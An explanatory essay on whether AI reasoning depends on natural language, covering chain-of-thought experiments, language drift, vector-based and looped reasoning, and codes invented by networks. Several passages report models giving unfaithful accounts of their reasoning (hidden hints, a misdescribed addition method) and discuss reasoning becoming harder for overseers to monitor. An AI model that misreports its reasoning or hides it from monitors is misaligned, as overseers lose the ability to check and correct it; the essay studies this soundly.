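On mathematics problems from two school competitions and a standard set called MATH-500, erasing the chain of thought lowered open models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. The small effect of shuffling sentences doesn't show that the order of the argument is unimportant, because the researchers shuffled them only after the model had finished writing. By then one sentence usually stated the answer, and the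 model only had to find it.

Meaningless filler text can sometimes improve a model's answers. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics without written reasoning rose from about 45% to 51% when the prompt included a few hundred filler tokens. Extra tokens let a model do more calculations in parallel, but they don't let it take more steps in sequence. The gain of about six points is small compared with the accuracy open models lose when they can't write out their reasoning.

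Other experiments have found chains of thought that have little effect on the model's answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding correct answers. They then cut off each chain of thought at every point and measured how much the cut changed the probability of the model's final answer. If the probability barely changed, the answer was in effect fixed before the model started writing.

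By this measure, the written reasoning became less important during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended up close to irrelevant. On one task, rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy rose while the text shrank into vague plans. Where the text had little effect, training a model to answer directly worked about as well. The text became reliably more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

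These findings are compatible with those of He and colleagues. If a model can answer in one pass, it doesn't need its chain of thought, and rewarding correct answers doesn't encourage it to use one. If it can't, it has to do the intermediate work in the text, because it has nowhere else to do it. Yu and colleagues were also able to make the text affect the answer more without a new kind of model, either by first training on a few good examples of reasoning or by adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer.

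Even when a model uses its chain of thought to reach an answer, the chain can leave out the true reason for that answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used it. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried the one, but it had used a different method. It had learned how people explain addition separately from how to add.

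Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that a model is reasoning when it imitates thinking out loud, tests what it has written and revises it. Such a model can solve problems that once took human thought, even though it lacks common sense and fails in ways people wouldn't. They think people who call these models "stochastic parrots" underestimate them, because the models, unlike parrots, learn from their own output.

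Critics object that predicting likely words can't amount to valid deduction. Kempt and Lavie answer that models can correct themselves. Their argument is persuasive for the chains of reasoning that He's team erased, but much less so for the idle ones in Yu's experiment, which imitate thinking out loud after the model has effectively chosen its answer.

### When the text stops looking like English

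If a model needs words only as a place to store its results, training might change the language it writes in. This seems to have happened with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. During training, its chains of thought also grew longer, it began writing "wait" and rechecking its work, and its score on a 2024 school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

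R1-Zero mixed the two languages because it started from a model trained on both, and the reward didn't depend on which one it used. Bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less accurate. The small loss is some evidence that keeping to one language hinders reasoning, although R1-Zero's mixed text was still made of ordinary words.

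Later models have produced stranger text. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning in which the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" appear before an announcement of the final code steps. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, is training on answers that a program can check.) They cite 2025 work by Jose, which found that models did considerably worse without the unreadable parts of their reasoning, so the odd text was apparently useful to them, whatever it meant.

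Sullivan and Koller also quote an example of the style of Anthropic's models, which users call "Claudish": "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." In plain English, this means "only owners can merge", which is half as long, so odd language isn't necessarily shorter.

They measure drift by how improbable the model would find what people write. For texts that people would write in response to a prompt, it is the average of

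log [ P(text, from people) / P(text, from the model) ]

They prove that training on answers alone puts no limit on this quantity, because the chain of thought can change in any way without affecting the reward, as long as the answer stays right. Training a model to imitate fixed examples does limit it, because the model imitates them less well if it moves too far from them.

They also prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that developers may be unable to keep reasoning readable without making the reasoning worse. That conclusion goes further than the proof supports. To earn the highest possible reward, a model has to put all its probability on the best answer, which leaves none for the other answers people give. That alone makes the measured drift infinite, even if the reasoning is in perfect English. The drift measure also doesn't distinguish a brilliant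 proof in plain English from gibberish, because people rarely write either.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change could be entirely in the answers but still count it as drift. They argue that if people usually reason their way to a wrong answer, a model that wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right answer would have to mean something different by it. But the model could instead reach the right answer by writing better reasoning.

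The experiments are more informative than the theorem. When a task required models to learn something new rather than use an ability they already had, answer-only training made them drift more than imitation did. Separate training runs that started from the same model and used the same data developed different oddities. If training were leading models towards a single, more efficient language, we would expect the runs to resemble each other more.

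### What keeps the text readable

Models start out writing readable text because they learned from people's writing. Writing "prime" helps a model use what it has learned about prime numbers, since that token already has the right associations. An invented symbol would need extra training data to acquire them.

Developers then add their own pressures. DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning before rewarding its answers. It also penalized both R1 and R1-Zero for moving away from a reference copy of the model. But the penalty was small, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 training steps. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero could therefore drift far from where it started while staying close to the current reference.

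The main pressures away from reasoning in readable sentences come from the training reward and the computation each token takes. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads. Every token takes another pass through the model, so a developer who wants to save computation has a reason to reward shorter chains. In the ball-and-cups example, writing "4" instead of "The ball is now under cup 4" reduces several tokens to one.

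This saving has a limit, because a developer can remove the English around the results but not the results themselves. In He's experiments, small models that wrote only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing on the rotation problem. More generally, no training method can fit a long series of dependent steps into a handful of tokens.

What remains may still express propositions. In the table of swaps, the first "4" is true if the ball is under cup 4 at that point and false otherwise, and the model uses it to work out what comes next. A shorthand that only the model could read might also express propositions. The pressure to save computation therefore casts more doubt on what Good said about natural language than on what he said about propositions.

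### Three minutes without writing

*Think Fast*, published in June 2026, tested 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 without written reasoning and rated the tasks by how long they take a person. Models had reached tasks that take a person just over three minutes, and this length was doubling about every 373 days. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so this rate implies that it could only do tasks that take a person a second or two.

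Greenblatt had reached a similar figure in December 2025 for mathematics alone. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take a person about three and a half minutes, and that this length was doubling about every nine months.

In three minutes, a person can do a fair amount of arithmetic or answer a question that requires combining several facts. But at one doubling every 373 days, models would need more than four years to get from three minutes to an hour.

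AI models managed tasks that take a person more than an hour much sooner when they could write out their reasoning. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimated in August 2025 that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, and later models have gone well beyond that. METR had estimated that the length of tasks models could complete doubled about every seven months over the previous six years, and nearer every four months since 2024. If that length doubles every four months with written reasoning, it grows eightfold in a year, while the length without writing only doubles.

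The comparison isn't exact, because METR's models also run code and see the results, and software tasks differ from short questions. Some of the difference therefore comes from using tools. But the gap is so large, and He's results with erased chains so clear, that written reasoning must account for much of it.

Progress in reasoning without writing may also vary between skills. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compared the probabilities that models assign with the best possible ones, on tasks that require working out a rule from the prompt. With deliberation off or at a minimum, newer releases from a leading laboratory were no better than older ones. The paper covered only nine releases, and the older and newer models required different interfaces, so this is weak evidence against the trend in *Think Fast*.

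Training models to write might limit what they can do without writing. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (2025) suggests that this training teaches them to avoid large internal leaps and spread their reasoning over many small steps, which would be sensible for a model that can write without limit. The paper measured such leaps by having models signal an answer through the language they replied in, so they could not write out any working first.

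For now, any reasoning that would take a person much longer than a few minutes has to pass through text because of how current transformers are designed. In a design known as recurrent depth, a model can pass vectors through the same layers several times before producing each token, which gives it more steps without any writing.

### Prose and proof in mathematics

Mathematics offers a rough test of Good's suggestion that scientific imagination may depend on natural language rather than formal logic, because people can write the same proof in either.

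The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². In prose, one can explain this with a square of dots, where each new odd number adds an L-shaped border to make the next square: 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 4 + 5 = 9. A proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, would normally show that the rule holds for zero and that adding 2*n* + 1 to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². The formal proof leaves no room for doubt, but it doesn't include the border that might have led someone to the rule.

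In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two systems on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for top school students. AlphaProof worked in the formal language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 used its own formal language for geometry. People first had to translate the problems into these languages. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

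AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's search method. It solved the hardest problem of the year, which only five students solved. This counts against Good's suggestion that natural language is essential, at least if solving such a problem takes imagination.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both used general language models that read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in prose, within the students' time limit. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI's proofs were in a clipped, note-like English that a mathematician would not have chosen, and Alexander Wei, who led the work, apologized for the style.

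These results don't establish that prose works better than formal logic, because the 2025 systems were a year newer and ran on different problems, and nobody trained two otherwise identical systems to compare the languages. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that produces proofs in Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems, and no system of either kind solved the sixth.

Before Aristotle writes a formal proof, it sketches an argument in prose and breaks it into smaller claims, which it then tries to prove in Lean. There is far more mathematical prose than Lean code, so a model that plans in prose can draw on more training data. Prose also lets it write "by symmetry" instead of spelling out each step, which saves tokens while it is still deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. Lean requires every step, which takes many tokens for a first attempt but is very useful for checking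 whether the attempt was right.

In January 2026, researchers used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together to settle problem 728 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5.2 Pro produced an argument in prose, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof that a computer could check. Nat Sothanaphan then rewrote the proof in ordinary mathematical prose so that people could follow it.

Finding the idea in prose and then checking it with logic fits Good's remark quite well. It does not show that prose is essential, since AlphaProof found its proofs by searching in Lean. Olympiad problems are also known to have been solved already, while a good deal of scientific imagination goes into choosing a question worth asking.

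## Reasoning in vectors without words

A transformer writes out its reasoning to get results from a late layer back to the first one. It could instead send back the vector itself, which can hold far more information than a word. Good's argument from economy then becomes an argument against reasoning in language, because if a machine saves resources by dropping the wording and keeping the meaning, it might save more by never choosing words.

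### The room in a token and in a vector

If a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, picking one token conveys at most 17 bits. The vector that the model picks it from might contain 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, for a total of 131,072 bits, which matches the vocabulary size only by coincidence. In theory, one vector could hold as much information as 7,710 tokens, or very roughly 6,000 English words.

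But a vector can carry less information than its size allows. A 16-bit number that records only whether a light is on carries one bit. Small differences between vectors matter only if later layers respond to them, so if a model can distinguish just four levels of each number, the whole vector holds at most 16,384 bits. It holds less if the numbers tend to rise and fall together. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, found this kind of redundancy in several language models, whose word vectors vary mostly along a small share of the available directions.

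The vector also adds no new information about the question, because the model computed it from the text so far, but it saves the model from repeating that work. An ordinary transformer already keeps much of the work in its cache of keys and values, which higher layers can use later. It has to express a result as a token only when a lower layer needs that result.

Tokens don't use their full 17 bits either. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) measured the uncertainty in the next-token predictions of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, as it worked on mathematics problems. The average was about 0.26 bits, roughly the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads 96% of the time. At most steps one token had nearly all the probability, so passing on the full set of probabilities would have added little.

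### Feeding a vector back in

In December 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues presented Coconut, a method that lets a model take several steps of reasoning without writing anything:

1. The model reads the question, and its last layer produces a vector as usual.
2. Instead of using this vector to pick a token, the model puts it where the next token's vector would go.
3. The vector passes through all the layers, which produces another vector, and the model repeats this a set number of times.
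4. The model switches back to picking tokens and writes its answer.

Coconut takes one pass through the model to produce each vector, the same as it takes to write a token. It therefore saves computation only if one vector replaces several tokens.

Nobody knows in advance what the right vectors are, so Hao and colleagues started from written solutions. They trained a model to write out every step, then replaced the first step with vectors and trained the model to produce the rest. They then replaced the second step as well, and so on until no written steps remained.

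The researchers who developed Coconut tested it on invented puzzles about categories. For example, if Rex is a dax, daxes are both wugs and zugs, and wugs are blickets, is Rex a blicket or a gorple? When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2, the model got 85.3% right with written steps and 99.0% with Coconut.

Coconut did much worse on arithmetic. In a comparison by Deng and colleagues, a Llama model with about a billion parameters solved 49.4% of a set of school word problems when it wrote out about 70 tokens of working. With Coconut, it used six vectors instead and solved 23.1%.

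### Running the same layers again

A model with recurrent depth loops through some of its own layers before it produces a token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built Huginn, a model of this kind, in 2025. It has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. The first two layers turn each token into a vector. The next four form a core, which combines that vector with a list of random numbers to produce a new list. The core then runs repeatedly, each time combining its last output with the same vector. After the last loop, the final two layers turn the result into a probability for each possible next token.

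With 32 loops, the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers before it writes a token. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops during training, with an average of 32, so that a user could choose the number later. They ran the model with as many as 64. In the problem of the ball and cups, such a model could in principle update the ball's position once per loop and write down only the final position.

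A looped model still writes tokens and can still write a chain of thought, but it does more computation before each token. In Coconut, vectors replace the written steps.

Looping saves storage but not computation per token. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2, an open model that runs the same 22 layers twice. Its weights take up no more memory than those of a 22-layer model, but it needs almost twice the computation. Its developers found that more than two passes gave barely any improvement and made training much slower.

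Some press reports describe the saving differently. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation. The two accounts could both be right if a small looped model does as well as a much larger ordinary one, or if it needs fewer tokens to reach an answer. Each loop still takes as much computation as the same number of new layers.

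### Several lines of reasoning at once

A more ambitious claim is that a single vector can hold several lines of reasoning at once, which researchers call superposition. In the puzzle about Rex, a model that writes its steps has to choose between "wug" and "zug". If it chooses "zug", which doesn't lead to the answer, it has to go back. The average of the vectors for "wug" and "zug" would let the model look up what follows from both in its next step.

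Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a two-layer transformer can search a network of links this way. If the network has 100 points and no point is more than five links from any other it leads to, five vector steps are enough to find out whether one point leads to another. For a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps, the best guarantee they knew of requires a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points. Like the theorems about written reasoning, this proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

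Good's listener did something similar when she kept "fifteen" at 0.6 and "fifty" at 0.4 until the rest of the sentence settled the matter. Deng and colleagues build their vectors by almost the same recipe. Their method, Latent-SFT, turns a vector into a probability α for each token in the vocabulary, then adds up the tokens' own vectors *e* with those weights:

*z* = α₁*e*₁ + α₂*e*₂ + …

For Good's listener, *z* would be 0.6 times the vector for "fifteen" plus 0.4 times the vector for "fifty".

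Mixing words is easier than mixing propositions, though. Suppose that either Anna took the car and Ben took the bus, or the other way round. A model could hold one vector for Anna and another for Ben, each an equal mixture of "car" and "bus", but those vectors wouldn't rule out both of them taking the car. To keep the two possibilities apart, the model would also have to record which choice for Anna goes with which choice for Ben, much as Smolensky's matrices record who loves whom.

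### Shorter chains

Latent-SFT also starts from written solutions. It inserts placeholders into the text and trains the model to encode the reasoning so far as a vector at each one. The model must then write the rest of the solution from those vectors, without access to the earlier text. Finally, it learns to produce the vectors by itself.

| Model and problems | Written working | Mixed vectors |
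|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, four sets of school arithmetic | 53.8% right, 56.5 tokens | 55.8% right, 10.3 vectors |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 73.8% right, 2,766 tokens | 79.8% right, 759 vectors |
| 7 billion parameters, 2024 school competition | 17.7% right, 4,016 tokens | 19.2% right, 1,484 vectors |

The chains are 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter, and accuracy is slightly higher. This is a much better result than Coconut's on arithmetic, and it shows a model can do at least some mathematics in fewer steps if the steps needn't be words.

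The largest figure probably overstates what the vectors contribute. For the small model, the researchers set the compression at two tokens per vector, so ten vectors should correspond to about 21 tokens of text rather than 56. A version with four tokens per vector used 5.6 vectors, again equivalent to about 22 tokens. Much of the saving may therefore come from shorter reasoning, which the model could also have written in words.

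Another problem with the competition result is that the token limit probably cut off many of the written chains before the model had finished. All the chains had a limit of about 4,000 tokens, and the written ones averaged 4,016.

Even if the factor of 5.5 is accurate, it is tiny compared with what a vector could hold. Each vector in the small Llama model has 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each would be enough for more than 1,900 tokens.

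To check for superposition, Deng and colleagues wrote several solutions to each problem and measured how much each vector supported each one. On average, the support was spread over three or four solutions. But different solutions often share intermediate results. They also didn't test whether removing one line of reasoning from a vector changed the answer.

### Removing the silent steps

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether models need their vectors, but they studied Coconut and a simpler method, not Latent-SFT. They took models that had learned to solve the category puzzles with Coconut, removed the vectors, and checked which of the two possible answers each model ranked higher. They also trained small models from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles.

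| Model | Correct with vectors | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, already trained on text | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, already trained on text | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, already trained on text | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 8 layers, trained from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The models that had already learned from text barely used their vectors. Hao and colleagues had designed the puzzles to require a search through several possibilities, but these models' internal states favoured the final answer from the first step. They seem to have solved the puzzle in one pass and then kept that answer. GPT-2 did better even without any vectors than it had with written steps, which suggests that the gain came from Coconut's training and not from reasoning in vectors.

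The models trained from scratch did depend on their vectors. They also showed signs of superposition, with the vector at each step giving most weight to the correct next category and some to the alternatives. Vector width mattered more than the number of layers. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues added layers to a model and shrank its vectors to keep its total size the same, accuracy fell from 96.0% with 768 numbers per vector to 72.4% with 320. The narrower model scored 70.0% without its silent steps, so it was hardly using them. A vector's extra room seems to help a model that has learned to search this way.

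Learning to predict text may hinder reasoning in vectors, because a model trained to choose one token at a time learns to commit to one in its last layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the model Pythia-1B equal mixtures of several words. Its last layers collapsed them towards a single token, and this tendency grew during training.

The simpler method, Soft Thinking, feeds a mixture of word vectors back into the model without further training. In QwQ-32B, the mixtures and the single most likely words led to nearly identical internal states. Deng and colleagues agree that methods of this kind amount to picking the most likely word, and they designed Latent-SFT partly to avoid this.

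So the two papers don't flatly contradict each other. Rizvi-Martel's results are strong evidence against crediting Coconut's success to superposition, but a model that can solve a puzzle in one pass needs neither silent nor written steps. A fairer test would remove the vectors from Latent-SFT on a problem too long to solve in one pass, such as the series of rotations that He and colleagues used for written chains. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for the shorter chains is stronger than the evidence for the parallel reasoning that is supposed to explain them.

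Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also doubt that mixtures of tokens are useful. Many of the mixtures they saw combined punctuation marks, such as two kinds of opening bracket, rather than two ideas. They think the real advantage of vectors may be the ability to express intermediate results that no word fits.

### What silent reasoning costs

An ordinary transformer is quick to train because the whole text is known in advance. Each layer can process all the tokens at the same time, so a model with 61 layers processes a text of 10,000 tokens in 61 sequential steps. If the model needed the previous token's final vector before it could start on the next token, the same text would take 610,000 steps. The total amount of arithmetic would be similar, but most of a large computer would sit idle unless it worked on many texts at once.

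Coconut has this problem for its silent steps, since each vector depends on the one before. Recurrent depth avoids it because all the tokens can go through the first loop together, then the second. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a compromise in which one part of the model processes the known text in parallel and another passes a vector from each token to the next. With 40 layers in the second part, a calculation could run through 40,000 layers over 1,000 tokens without being converted into words along the way. Zhang acknowledges that the design has not yet been shown to improve reasoning or efficiency.

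Human text also contains no examples of the vectors a model should compute while solving a problem, although it contains many written solutions. Coconut and Latent-SFT get around this by working from written solutions, so their vectors begin as a compressed form of reasoning in words. Natasha Butt and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train chains of vectors, and reported results in mathematics comparable to those of written chains. Recurrent depth also needs no such examples, because the model can learn from ordinary text which loops lead to the right next token.

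The last disadvantage is that errors may build up. Suppose a model stores the ball's position as a number in a vector, and each step adds an independent random error of about 0.1. After 100 steps the errors typically add up to about 1, enough to put the ball under the wrong cup. A model that writes the position down after each step has to round 4.1 to "4", so the next step starts without the error. This is Good's regeneration applied to the machine's own thoughts. It also has the drawback he described, that an error large enough to turn a 4 into a 5 becomes permanent.

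There is little direct evidence on how much this matters. In the closest test, Deng and colleagues compared their mixtures of word vectors with the raw vectors that Coconut uses. Mixing is a partial form of regeneration because it pulls the vector back towards the model's standard word vectors without forcing a choice between them. On MATH-500, the model scored 79.8% with mixtures and 67.8% with raw vectors.

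Another possible reason the raw vectors did worse is that a model's final vectors are statistically quite different from the word vectors its first layer learned to read, so feeding them back in could cause trouble at the first step. If accumulated errors were the main problem, the loss should grow with the length of the chain. With raw vectors, the small model lost about 15% of its correct answers on arithmetic, where chains had about ten vectors, and the larger model lost the same share on MATH-500, where chains had about 700. The loss rose to about 60% on the competition problems, where chains had about 1,500 vectors, but those problems were also much harder.

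The evidence from looped models is mixed. Huginn could run for twice its average number of training loops, helped by a design that gives the core the original input again on every loop. Fu and colleagues reportedly found in 2026 that plain looped transformers with 318 million parameters got worse somewhere between three and six loops and failed completely at nine, while a stabilised version could train with twelve.

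Regeneration can also work without words. Some systems for compressing speech and images already round each vector to the nearest entry in a list learned in training. A reasoning model could do the same with a private list of standard vectors. It would then keep Good's protection against noise, and in a sense his standard items, without using a natural language.

### GPT-6 Astra and other looped models

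On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model GPT-6 Astra. Its source was an unnamed person who knew about the model's development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim (2026) reports in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and that OpenAI referred requests for more detail back to his statement. Kahn adds that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the recurrence to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details later.

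OpenAI has given an upper limit on Astra's depth, but not the number of layers or loops, and it has never published GPT-4's depth. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates OpenAI's claim with 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, but both numbers are guesses.

Raschka argues that looped transformers can still write a chain of thought, since running some layers again doesn't prevent it. He rejects Kahn's description, which suggests that these models write only the final answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports Raschka. It says that OpenAI's reasoning models, including Astra, can produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and it reports tests of Astra's. The card also reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, though according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*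 (Axios, 2026), the company thinks Astra still struggles to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require.

OpenAI hasn't said what share of Astra's reasoning takes place in text. But suppose it had 240 layers, twice the number guessed for GPT-4, and wrote 5,000 tokens before answering. Its calculation could then run through 1.2 million layers in a row, writing a token after every 240. A chain of dependent steps that long would have to pass through the text thousands of times.

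Astral Codex Ten offers two reasons for a laboratory to loop layers a few times instead of a thousand. First, a model that loops more per token can process fewer tokens on a fixed budget. Second, models learned to reason from human writing, which teaches them to continue a line of thought in words but not in vectors. Looping a layer also adds no new knowledge, unlike adding a layer with its own weights.

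Other laboratories have since published more than OpenAI has. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (November 2026) describes an open model with 26.4 billion parameters that runs its middle layers three times for every token. Looping raises the number of parameters used per token from 3.4 billion to 5.4 billion, counting repeats, which adds almost 60% to the computation per token.

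The company also trained a research version with a variable number of loops. Without written reasoning, this model could manage tasks that take a person 16 seconds when it used one pass, and 37 seconds when it used three. If the two measures are comparable, a gain of that size would take about 15 months at the rate of progress reported in *Think Fast*. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, the model kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had trained with, which is some evidence that errors do not build up rapidly. Its written chains of thought got shorter as the loops increased, but people could still read them.

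More loops didn't help the research version answer questions that require factual knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that knowledge depends mostly on the total number of parameters. So although looping lets a machine do more with facts it already has, it does little to achieve the saving Good had in mind, which was in how a machine stores knowledge.

GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is another example. According to the business site Inc. Russia, Z.ai further trained an existing model to run 28 of its layers twice. In the company's own tests, the model did better at mathematics, science and long texts, and on some benchmarks it used 10% to 14% fewer reasoning tokens.

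Writing 14% fewer tokens probably does not save computation here. It would do so only if each token took less than about 16% more computation. If all layers use the same amount, running 28 of them twice would stay within that limit only in a model with more than 170 layers. Z.ai seems to be using extra computation to get better answers, and the shorter chains of thought offset part of the increase. The company also found that the model sometimes reasons for too long, and is looking at ways to give hard problems more loops than easy ones.

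### Whether silent reasoning is wordless

A model's reasoning can be expressible in words even when the model doesn't write any. In Rizvi-Martel's models trained from scratch, the vectors used in place of written steps contained the names of the puzzle's categories. But the researchers read each vector by scoring it against the model's vocabulary, which would miss any content that no token expresses. Latent-SFT's vectors are mixtures of words by design, so they can't show whether vectors can hold such content either.

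In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported that a language model has an internal workspace holding representations that the model can put into words. A person who silently remembers that a bridge is closed can usually say so when asked, and her thought has the same content whether or not she speaks. If a model's silent reasoning goes through a workspace like this, it would happen without words but have content that words can express. That would count against the claim that the model thinks in English, but the model could still think in propositions.

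However, being able to report "bridge" and "closed" doesn't show which proposition they form, just as *kill* and *humans* didn't show which proposition they formed. Researchers would still have to show that the workspace keeps the parts in the right arrangement and that the model draws conclusions from them.

Models also do some computation that they can't report. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match its actual method. More loops would give a model more room for such calculations, and training that rewards only correct answers doesn't favor keeping the results in a form the model could put into words.

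## Language between machines

A machine that reasons in vectors may still have to exchange information with other machines. In his 1962 essay, Good thought it would be economical for machines to communicate so closely that they could act as one, which human committees can't do because they have to talk. He saw no need to work out the method, because the machines would suggest one themselves. If the links were tight enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He imagined the first American and Russian machines meeting at a summit conference and deciding to join together.

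In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected superhuman minds to communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than those of speech or writing. He thought such minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, much as Churchland imagined linked brains sharing their states.

Neither argument rules out natural language. Speech is slow, but an ordinary digital link can send the text of a novel in a fraction of a second. In 2025 the programmers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko demonstrated two voice assistants that switched from spoken English to beeps after each had identified the other as a machine. The beeps encoded English text. For language models, text is slow mainly because the sender has to produce it one token at a time and the receiver then has to process it all again.

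### Copies that share their weights

Identical machines can share what they have learned without sending messages. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) describes thousands of copies of one model that each learn from different data. Each copy computes how it would change its weights to fit its own data. The copies then average these changes, and all apply the average. If one copy would raise a certain weight by 0.04 and another would lower it by 0.02, both raise it by 0.01. They stay identical, and each has learned from data that only the other saw. Developers already train large models in much this way.

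Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, compares this with human teaching. According to a summary of one of his lectures on the website Stellar Moments, a sentence contains roughly 100 bits, and copies can share information billions of times more efficiently than people can. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. A person speaking at 39 bits a second would need about 800 years to say that much.

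But the size of a message doesn't measure how much the receiver learns from it. A copy calculates its weight changes from the data it has seen and the weights that all the copies share, so the changes can't contain more information than the data does. A copy that has read a 10,000-token article could send the article in about 170,000 bits, and the others could then calculate the same changes. Sending the weight changes instead would save the others that computation, but it would take a trillion bits.

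It is also a poor way to pass on news. If one copy finds out that the bridge is closed, it can tell the others in a sentence, whereas training them on that single statement might not work, as the experiments with invented biographies showed.

Averaging works only if each weight does the same job in every copy. Separately trained networks can fail this condition even if they have the same architecture. Suppose the first unit in one network responds to cats and the second to dogs, while the other network has them in the opposite order. Averaging the networks would produce two units that confuse cats with dogs. In 2022 Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues merged some separately trained image networks by first reordering the units of one to match the other. Reordering can't help if the networks have learned different concepts, and networks of different sizes don't have the same number of weights to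 average.

Hinton also considers analogue computers, whose weights suit only the hardware they learned on. According to an extract from his abstract on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, one such computer could learn from another by mimicking its outputs, a process he calls slow and painful. Digital models of different designs can also learn from each other's outputs. DeepSeek, for example, trained several smaller models on text that its R1 model had written, so they learned from R1 through language.

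### Codes that networks invented

Machines that can't share weights need a common code, but it doesn't have to be a human language. In the late 2010s, researchers gave small neural networks a set of meaningless symbols and a task that required cooperation, and the networks developed their own codes.

In a 2017 experiment by Satwik Kottur and colleagues, one network saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style. Each property had four possible values, so there were 64 objects. A second network couldn't see the object but had to report two of its properties. The two networks exchanged single symbols for two rounds, and both got a reward if the report was right.

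When the network that saw the object had 64 symbols, it used them essentially to number the objects. The pair did almost perfectly on objects they had trained on, but got both properties right for only about a quarter of new ones. With 12 symbols, one for each value, they still scored below 40% on new objects. They reached about three-quarters only after the researchers cut the symbols to four and erased that network's memory between rounds. The network then had to answer each question separately, and the same symbol could mean "blue" as the answer to one question and "square" as the answer to another.

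In a 2019 study by Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues, one neural network had to identify each of 1,000 items to another by sending a string of symbols. Some items came up much more often than others. The networks gave the most common items the longest messages, whereas people tend to use short words for common things. Long messages were easier for the receiver to tell apart, and the sender wasn't penalised for length. When the researchers added a penalty, common items got shorter messages.

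In 2020 Chaabouni and colleagues found that networks didn't need a compositional code to describe new combinations of properties. Networks that had trained on enough different items could describe new ones, and those with more compositional codes did no better. However, compositional codes were easier for new networks to learn, even when the new networks had a different design.

A code can become more like a language when symbols are scarce, memory is limited, long messages are penalised and new learners keep arriving. Machines would still face some of these pressures without people, since computation would use resources and they would have to teach their successors. But these pressures don't favour English over any other efficient code that is easy to learn.

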